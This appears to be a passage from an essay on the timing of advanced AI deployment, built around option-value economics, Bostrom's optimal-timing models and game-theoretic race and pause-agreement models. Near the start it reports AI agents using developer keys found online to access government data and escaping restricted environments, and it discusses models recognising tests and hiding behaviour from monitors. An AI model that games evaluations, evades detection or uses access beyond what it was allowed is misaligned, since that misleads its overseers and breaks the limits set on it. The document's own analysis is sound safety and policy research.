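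The dam example shows how this can make waiting harmful. Suppose the government believes the fish study is right four times in five, but the study is no better than a coin toss. The government will build half of the good dams and half of the bad ones, so waiting is worth only 0.5. Waiting and ignoring the study would have been worth 1, and building at once would have been worth 2. Quasi-option value can't be negative when the government knows how reliable its information is, but a government that trusts a bad study can end up worse off than one that learns nothing.

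AI testing could go wrong in the same way. If newer models become better at recognising tests, their results will improve even if their behaviour outside the tests doesn't, and developers will grow more confident for the wrong reason. One safeguard is to plant a known fault in a model and ask testers who don't know about it to find it. The developer could then use their success rate to estimate directly how far to trust a test that finds no faults, at least for faults of that kind.

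### Dangers that appear early and at small scale

People who expect to learn in time can point out that the failures of 2026 were early warnings. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and said it would track such behaviour regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents had also used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, but stole no confidential federal records. In such cases a system exceeded its instructions or got round a barrier, as people fear would happen in a loss of control, but humans could still stop it and study what had happened.

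These incidents are good evidence that people can learn something about loss of control before it happens. Before them, a developer might have doubted that a model would break out of a restricted environment just to finish a task. Developers can now test for that behaviour and measure whether a change in training makes it rarer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) notes that the September pause was the company's second in three months, so small failures were enough to interrupt costly work.

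Small failures are less informative about a system that could hide its behaviour or do irreparable harm on its first attempt. If incidents become rarer, either the safeguards have worked or the models have become better at avoiding detection, and counting incidents can't show which. Monitoring what happens inside a model might show which, and this is one reason interpretability work matters to the decision to wait.

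## What is lost by delaying advanced AI?

While people wait for better evidence about AI, they go without the benefits more advanced systems would have brought. Many of those benefits would still arrive, but later. If a delay means that cheap legal advice from AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, people lose ten years of it but have it from then on. Those ten years are like the 1 that the government gives up by building the dam late.

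Other benefits would come too late for the people who needed them. Someone who dies of cancer in 2035 gains nothing from a cure discovered in 2040. For that patient the loss from delay is irreversible, as it was for the Indian children who went blind while Golden Rice awaited approval.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI led to cures for ageing and disease, and delaying AI by a year delayed those cures by a year, up to 62 million people would miss the chance of a much longer life for each year of delay. The number would be lower if medical progress were limited by clinical trials rather than a shortage of ideas, or if many people could not get the cures.

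A disaster during the delay could prevent everyone from getting the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that advanced AI could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, so a delay leaves them facing these dangers without its help for longer. He also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, in which case the benefits would never arrive.

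### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom compares building superintelligence (roughly, AI that is far more capable than people in almost every field) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette. His analysis takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves possible future generations for later work.

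His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

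(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

This threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The model also compares acting now with never acting, as the conventional analyst did with the dam. Launching now at 90 percent risk may be better than never launching, but much worse than launching in ten years at 20 percent risk.

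### The best time to launch

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which that risk falls. After a delay of t years, the expected number of years a person has left, counted from today, is

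E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer when the risk has fallen to P. Per year of waiting, safety work lowers the chance of failure by rP, which is worth 1,400rP years of life. People also get to live the extra year. But they face a chance m₀ of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. The gains and losses balance when

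1,400rP + 1 = 1,400m₀(1 − P)

which gives

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

A fall of 10 percent over a year corresponds to a continuous rate r of about 0.105, so P is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. The risk takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105, or 9.4 years, to fall that far. (With a continuous rate of exactly 0.1, the answers are 9.5 years and 19.4 percent.)

Bostrom's appendix derives the same formula by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero, and his table of results also gives 9.4 years for this case. Another entry in the table is wrong. It gives 14.3 years as the best delay for a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, but the formula gives 31.4 years. A reader noted the error in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong.

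| Delay | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |

The best delay adds about 210 years to life expectancy, even though a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch. But its exact length matters little, since any delay between 3 and 19 years comes within 10 percent of the best result.

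Nobody learns anything in this model, because everyone knows from the start how fast the risk will fall. The whole 210 years is therefore postponement value, and the quasi-option value is zero. The delay is like waiting for engineers to finish a better fish ladder, with no doubt about how well it will work.

The model also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Its constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives people the right number of remaining years on average, but the actual rate is now less than 0.8 percent (62 million deaths a year among eight billion people). Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. The balance above depends only on the death rate around the time of launch. If that rate were 1 percent a year, the best plan would be to wait about 17 years and launch at a risk of 8 percent.

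That change is larger than the ones Bostrom gets by adding other considerations to this case. Discounting later years at 3 percent lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, and moderate risk aversion then raises it to 8.4.

The best delay depends more on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk fell by 90 percent a year, the best delay in the model would be 1.7 years, because the work would soon be done. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately at a 50 percent risk would be best, because waiting would add too little safety to make up for the deaths during the delay.

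The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would usually choose an earlier date.

### A short pause at the end

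Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress in a burst once a system capable of superintelligence exists, and then see diminishing returns. He expects the burst because researchers, who until then can study only weaker predecessors, will be able to test the system itself and use it to speed up their work.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to about 26 percent in 1.3 years, and launching then is optimal in the model. If it starts at 80 percent, the optimal pause is 6.3 years.

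The burst can also be a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose development would normally take five years, with the risk falling by only 5 percent a year. If developers could build the system immediately, the best choice in the model is to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching five years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the size of the burst is an assumption, and developers who hurried and then found no burst would have given up safety work for nothing. The plan also requires developers to be able to pause at the end, which competition from rivals may make impossible.

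Medical advances that didn't depend on superintelligence would reduce the losses from waiting. If they cut the death rate to 1/1,400 when the pause began, the best pause in the first scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years at a lower discount rate.

### When tests can reveal the risk

Only the last of Bostrom's models includes learning. In it, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at the time.

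The average risk has fallen to 40 percent by the time of the first test. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. One test does little to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, since a system would pass 90 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second. Repeated failures, however, do identify the worst systems.

The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results, not a launch date fixed in advance. In the scenario where the system already exists, the average wait under this rule is 1.4 years if the starting risk was really 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly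 raises the risk, because good results justify launching sooner.

Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent, and this gain is the value of information from the tests. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers will act on them. The model leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Such a system would pass more often than the model predicts, and developers would launch too soon.

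The dam formula suggests another reason why learning adds so little. In the simplest version, there is no discounting, half of all possible systems are safe, half are fatal, and a perfect test can tell them apart. Compared with never launching, a safe system adds 1,360 years of life and a fatal one takes away 40. Weighted by their probabilities, these are 680 and 20 years, and the quasi-option value is the smaller figure, only 20 years.

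Even a perfect test would then justify waiting only about 14 months. After that, people would lose more by dying before a good launch than they would gain by avoiding a bad one. In the earlier model, waiting 9.4 years made sense because safety work was repairing the system, and repairing it is worth far more than finding out that it is fatal and giving it up.

### Counting future generations

The figure of 20 is so small because the model counts a catastrophe as the loss of about 40 years for each living person. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) took the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom later summarized that paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

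Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years if it survives. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1 percent of that future, the same as the expected loss from a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. The deaths during the delay would still be a loss, but on this view a tiny one compared with the loss of all the people who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

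Delay also has a cost on the impersonal view, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off, with a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives and reaches a good future. As Bostrom describes the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If the risk of a failed launch falls at rate r and the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes is m, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

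P = m/(m + r)

This formula is almost the same as the previous one, but it uses the chance that humanity dies out instead of the chance that an individual dies. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The planner should wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.9 percent. With the same safety research, a planner who counts only the people alive today would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6 percent.

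Most people probably hold a view somewhere between these two. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, that sacrifice lengthens the recommended delay from 8 months to 11 years. If the risk instead starts at 50 percent, the sacrifice roughly doubles the delay to almost 20 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. A modest concern for the future is enough to change the recommendation because waiting longer reduces life expectancy only slightly when it is near its peak.

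### Objections and replies

Bostrom had spent years warning about existential risk, and the 2026 paper dismayed some people who had learned from him. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He expects most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises the paper for not mentioning consent.

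The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient with heart disease decides for herself and risks only her own life, while an AI launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that it can be useful to work out the trade-offs for a patient who will make the final decision. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may decide for eight billion people.

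Kulveit also pointed out that people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but added that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He also thought AI might make the world easier to understand.

Häggström suspects that the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown the paper's advice while still promoting it. Bostrom told his LessWrong critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, though it may be part of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy. But as Oliver Habryka pointed out, in the conclusion Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without limiting this to the person-affecting view. A reader could easily take the conclusion for his overall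 judgement.

Habryka's main objection was that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is closer to actual policy than the impersonal one. But, as Habryka replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

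Other readers argued about whether a delay harms the people who die waiting. One said that slower medical progress is only a forgone benefit, and compared the person who delays it to a scientist who retires before discovering a cure. Another answered that a government forbidding the research is more like someone holding a surgeon at gunpoint. The distinction may affect who deserves blame, but the patient loses the same number of years either way. If causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, that also counts against a failed launch, which would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

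Some deaths might be reversible. A reader called quetzal_rainbow suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If half of those who died before the launch could be revived afterwards, the best delay in the worked case would grow from 9.4 to about 17 years. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He thought existing preservation methods might already work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

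The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Some readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the 97 percent threshold would fall to about 65 percent. Unequal access would matter too, because people who never received the longer life would bear the risk of the launch and get little in return.

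Even if each generation recalculated the best delay for the people then alive, the launch would still happen, because the risk keeps falling. One reader had worried that each generation would always choose to wait a few more years. In the worked case, people who recalculated after one year would start from a risk of 45 percent and choose to wait a further 8.4 years. Bostrom does discuss a more realistic version of this worry, in which people are so reluctant to face an immediate danger that they postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

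### How much risk do other models accept?

The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a planner who chooses how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the choice depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and the planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 5, and AI would either multiply everyone's consumption by 50 or kill everyone. With logarithmic utility, the extra consumption adds 3.9 to the value of a year, so people should accept up to a 44 percent risk of death. If extra consumption loses its value faster (γ = 2), it adds only about 1, and the limit falls to 16 percent. If AI also doubled people's remaining lifespans, that limit would rise from 16 to 58 percent. Longer lives therefore justify far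 more risk than higher consumption does, at least for people who are already comfortable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in work he later revised with Philip Trammell, argued that slower growth could be dangerous. In Bostrom's summary, people can already build technologies that could destroy humanity, but are still too poor to spend much of their income on preventing this. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term. A century with a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction carries a total risk of 39 percent, while 50 years at 0.8 percent carries 33 percent. But if faster growth more than doubled the yearly risk, halving the dangerous period would not reduce the total risk.

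| Model | What the planner wants | What happens to the risk | Does anyone learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Survival of humanity | Launch risk falls with safety work | No |
| Jones | Consumption and longer lives | Yearly risk stays constant while AI runs | No |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Consumption and long-run survival | Changes with technology and spending on safety | No |
| Bostrom, basic model | Years of life for existing people | Launch risk falls with safety work | No |
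| Bostrom, with tests | The same, with discounting and risk aversion | Launch risk falls with safety work | Yes, from tests |

Only the last of these models includes a reason to wait for information, and even there the planner knows from the start how fast safety work will proceed. In practice, that speed is one of the main things people disagree about. News about it could lead some planners to launch sooner and others to wait longer. Suppose that in the worked case researchers discovered that the risk would fall by 1 percent a year instead of 10. A planner who counts only existing people should then launch immediately, at a risk of 50 percent. One who cares only about humanity's survival, with the same 0.1 percent hazard of extinction from other causes, should extend the delay from 38 years to about 170.

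## Does the option to wait survive competition between developers?

The government in the dam example controls the site, so nobody else can build while it waits for the report. Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed a single decision-maker. An AI developer decides only when to release its own system. If it waits and a rival doesn't, waiting may only change which of them takes the irreversible step.

The chance s that the site is still available after a wait was a fixed number in the earlier examples. With a rival developer, s depends on the rival's choice, which depends on what the rival expects the first developer to do.

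### Two developers and one site

Suppose two private developers, A and B, want the same site. If only one builds now, it gets the site and the other gets nothing. If both try to build now, each has an even chance of getting it. If both wait, they read a perfect report on the river, and in the good case each again has an even chance of getting the site.

| | B builds now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A builds now | 1 each | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
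| A waits | A gets 0, B gets 2 | 2.5 each |

If A expects B to wait, it should wait too, because 2.5 is more than 2. If A expects B to build, it should build, because 1 is more than 0. So both developers waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both building, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will wait is more than two-thirds.

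A slightly larger early gain removes the equilibrium in which both developers wait. If building now brought 2 in the first period instead of 1, building alone would be worth 3, and each developer would build whatever it expected the other to do. Each would then get 1.5 instead of the 2.5 it would have got if both had waited. A single owner would wait as long as the early gain was below 4, but two rivals can both wait only if it is below 1.5. Adding a third developer has the same effect even at the original gain of 1, because each developer's share from waiting would be a third of 5, which is less than the 2 it could get by building alone.

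Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, describes the extreme case, in which a firm that hesitates loses the whole project to a rival. The firm then has to invest now or never, so its option value is zero. But firms with rivals may still have reason to wait. In a patent race, both firms may prefer to hold off because starting research early may only prompt the other to start too, leaving them with equal chances of winning. A firm may also want to go second so that it can see whether the first one fails. This reason is weaker for AI developers, because the first developer's failure could harm the second as well.

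Competition also changes what information is worth. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry and Dixit–Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, extended both option values to a game by reinterpreting quasi-option value as how much the prospect of information changes the surplus from conservation. In the standard model, the value of information equals the Dixit–Pindyck value (both are 3 for the original dam). They showed that the two are no longer equivalent when the players' choices affect one another.

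In a game, the value of information depends partly on how rivals respond to it. Suppose only A will see the report, and both developers must bid for the site simultaneously in the second period. If B waited and then bid without the report, it would share the good rivers with A and get all the bad ones, for an average loss of 1.5. So B builds now, and A, expecting this, builds now too. The private report is therefore worth nothing to A. A report that both could read would be worth 1.5 to each if it led them both to wait.

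### When everyone bears the loss

A larger possible loss would make a single owner more cautious. Whether it makes rivals more cautious depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose each developer would lose 8 from a bad dam, whoever builds it, because both depend on the fishery. If B is certain to build, A faces the expected loss of 4 whether or not it joins the race. Joining gives A an even chance of the dam's benefits, which are worth 6 on average, so A gains 3 by joining, and would gain the same 3 if the possible loss were 80 or 8,000.

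Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the AI race on this point. Two identical players, which could be countries, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, worth V if it is safe. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. A catastrophe costs each player D. The follower receives a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

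Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. A player therefore deploys once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and is 80 percent likely to be safe, a catastrophe would cost each player 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, although the leader can expect to gain from deploying only if it is worth more than 37.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize reached 62.5. If a catastrophe cost each player 1,000, the leader's break-even point would rise to 262.5 and the planner's threshold to 512.5, but the players would still deploy at 12.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

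A player that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it put its own chance of safe deployment at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, the threshold in the first example would fall from 12.5 to zero. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs.

One such rule would penalize only the leader for unsafe deployment, since a penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel. To match the planner's threshold, the leader would have to risk forfeiting 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could post if D is the loss from global ruin. Sharing the prize also works. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent would raise the threshold from 12.5 to the planner's 62.5. A leader could also stop racing for a while if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy.

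The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys now. Tan never compares deploying now with a situation in which nobody deploys yet. In the two-developer dam, if B would wait and the shared loss is 8, building alone is worth 2 to A and waiting together is worth 2.5. If the loss is 80, waiting together is still worth 2.5, but building alone is worth −34. With a loss of 80, A should wait if it sees at least an 8 percent chance that B will too, compared with 86 percent when the loss is 8.

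Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, modelled the choice before a race starts and found that restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because shared danger can strongly restrain a developer, but that restraint disappears if the developer is sure its rival will go ahead.

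### When rivals can see each other stop

Whether a developer can expect restraint from its rival depends partly on what each can observe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. The danger ends when both firms have stopped.

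If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the technology level at which the hazard rate equals the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it carried on alone. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms could go on to about 3.5, where the hazard rate is nearly twice as high.

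The ceiling on the hazard rate protects the firms' profits, but it may be far too high for everyone else. If continuing alone would raise a firm's profit by 30 percent a year, the firms may continue until the hazard rate also reaches 30 percent a year.

When news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Distrust is a worse problem than delay. In one example, each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, racing would cause a disaster within one unit of time on average, and news of a stop takes two units to arrive. Every equilibrium then ends in ruin if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. If each puts it at 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms would race forever is at most about 4 percent.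 Both figures are low because the danger is so extreme that stopping is attractive even when the rival might not follow.

Better monitoring can make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust. If a firm can quickly learn what its rival is doing, it loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem by making it worthwhile to stop first.

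The main result changes if systems already built remain dangerous. Stopping then doesn't remove that danger, so firms respond to how fast the risk is growing, and they won't stop for a risk that is high but steady. The ceiling also disappears if firms can restart. The threat to resume could make both firms stop earlier, but it could also sustain a race beyond the original ceiling.

### Keeping pace with safety research

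In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and speed up at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, rising risk.

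The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Both race, or both keep pace with safety | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Both keep pace with safety | Above 1 |

At low risk, racing is worth more than keeping pace, and a firm can get at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. In the middle range, a firm will slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing after catching up. At high risk, a leader would slow down for a while even beside a rival that always races, because a spell without danger is worth more than the part of its lead that it gives up. (These results apply when the firms start close to the safety line. If they are already far ahead of it, they may race on.)

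Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, whereas Tan found that it made no difference. The leader can lower the risk by slowing down, but Tan's player can't, because the rival deploys anyway. Faster safety research and greater patience also favour restraint. If safety research moved at 90 percent of top speed, the two limits in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

The firms count only their own lost profits. Both would still race at an effective hazard just below 0.5, which means a 39 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time. If they also counted other people's losses, a lower risk would be enough to stop them from racing.

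Restraint is harder to sustain when companies keep secret the models they use only internally. If firms reveal a model only when they deploy it, six months after building it, and safety research moves at half of top speed, a firm that secretly switched to full speed could gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, restraint may hold only if the lag between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten this lag.

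The models in Tan and in Fudenberg and Koh include no news that could change the players' beliefs about the danger. The players know from the start how quickly safety will improve or how the hazard depends on the technology, so the value that competition destroys is postponement value. The same pressure to move first would also destroy quasi-option value, but the models don't measure how much, and Tan explicitly leaves the task of valuing the option to wait to later research.

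### How long can a leader wait?

A developer with a lead can wait until its rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates this time for two countries, one of them six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts and these rates stay constant, the follower draws level after

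ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months

Copying slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In Gan's calibration, where research also speeds up over time, copying provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and catching up takes 12 months.

Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements, and chose the other parameters to fit. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the same starting gap.

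In the calibration, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause for that long. A unilateral pause therefore brings most of the benefit of a joint one, but the leader can't pause longer without being overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

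These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent, because the slower country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes.

Slowing down at the wrong time can also increase the risk. Considering only the leader's programme, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But with the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it delays the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable, and this gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous ones. A leader can gain time by protecting its methods. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

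### An agreement with a time limit

In Gan's model, a joint pause freezes both countries' capabilities, but their computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it cheated at month 12, and only 5.7 at month 24. The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to respond to cheating, even though the visible gap in capabilities stays the same.

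Gan combines this with a game in which cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1 if it does, because the race then resumes. Cheating is therefore worth less on average than cooperating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent. This means monitoring can deter a rational country from cheating even if it would probably miss an actual attempt.

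As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
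|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

If the agreement also froze computing power, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, and so would the time to respond.

The dates are illustrations, since Gan had no evidence for the values that countries place on survival and control. The game treats being overtaken as decisive. In the calibration, though, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause would still finish first after restarting, so a country that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat. Finally, the game assumes that a race is less dangerous than the 80 percent risk in the calibration. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather stay paused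 than race in response to cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

When developers are level and each expects the others to go ahead, competition can destroy the case for waiting alone. It weakens that case much less for a developer with a secure lead. If the nearest rival needs a year to catch up and the fish report takes six months, the site is safe for the whole wait, and waiting is worth the full 5. An 11-day pause, like OpenAI's in September 2026, would use up little of such a lead. But the leader needs to know how far behind its rivals are, which is hard if they keep their best models secret.

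A developer with a lead can wait without losing its opportunity to deploy, but its waiting does not necessarily protect the public. Suppose the leader waits, discovers that its system would be catastrophic and abandons it. If the follower reaches the same point a year later and deploys, the wait has only postponed the disaster. To prevent a disaster that would affect everyone, the leader must also persuade the follower with what it has learned, or there must be some way to stop the follower from deploying.

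Competition makes it difficult for a developer to wait alone, which is also why an agreement to wait can be valuable. The two developers in the original table get 1 each by racing and 2.5 each by waiting, so an agreement that makes waiting safe should be worth up to 3 to them together. A single owner gains the same 3 by waiting, without needing an agreement.

But a close race, which makes an agreement necessary, also makes it harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up so quickly that neither country would pay for enough monitoring, even at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. Between close rivals, cheaper monitoring may therefore matter more than a stronger wish to cooperate.

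An agreement to wait is also worth no more than the information the developers gain by waiting. If the study detects only a quarter of bad rivers, waiting together would be worth 2 in total, the same as racing, so the developers should pay nothing for the agreement.

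## What rules for AI development follow from the argument?

Suppose a law bans the dam for ten years and then lets construction start whatever the fish study finds. Under that law the dam is worth 1, less than the 2 from building at once. A permanent ban is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 only if the government builds after a good report and refuses after a bad one. Quasi-option value therefore supports rules that respond to evidence. A fixed delay needs a different justification, such as safety work that will make the technology less dangerous in the meantime.

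### Paying for the power to stop

So far the government could refuse the dam at no cost. Suppose instead that a private company will build in the second period unless the government has set up an agency that can stop it. Without the agency, waiting is worth only 1 and starting now is worth 2, so the government should let the company start now. With the agency and a perfect report, waiting is worth 5, so the government should pay up to 3 for the agency. If the study detects only half of bad rivers, the agency is worth 1, and if it detects a quarter, the agency is worth nothing. A government that pays for the power to stop a project therefore wastes its money unless someone also pays for the research that would show when to use that power.

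The government has to fund the agency before it knows whether the agency will be needed. Half the time the river turns out to be good, and critics can then point to years of salaries for inspectors who stopped nothing. The agency also has to be ready in time. An agency that takes two years to set up can't help if the warning comes one year before construction.

Officials may also misuse the power to block projects. If they blocked three out of every five good dams, waiting for a perfect report would be worth only 2, the same as building at once.

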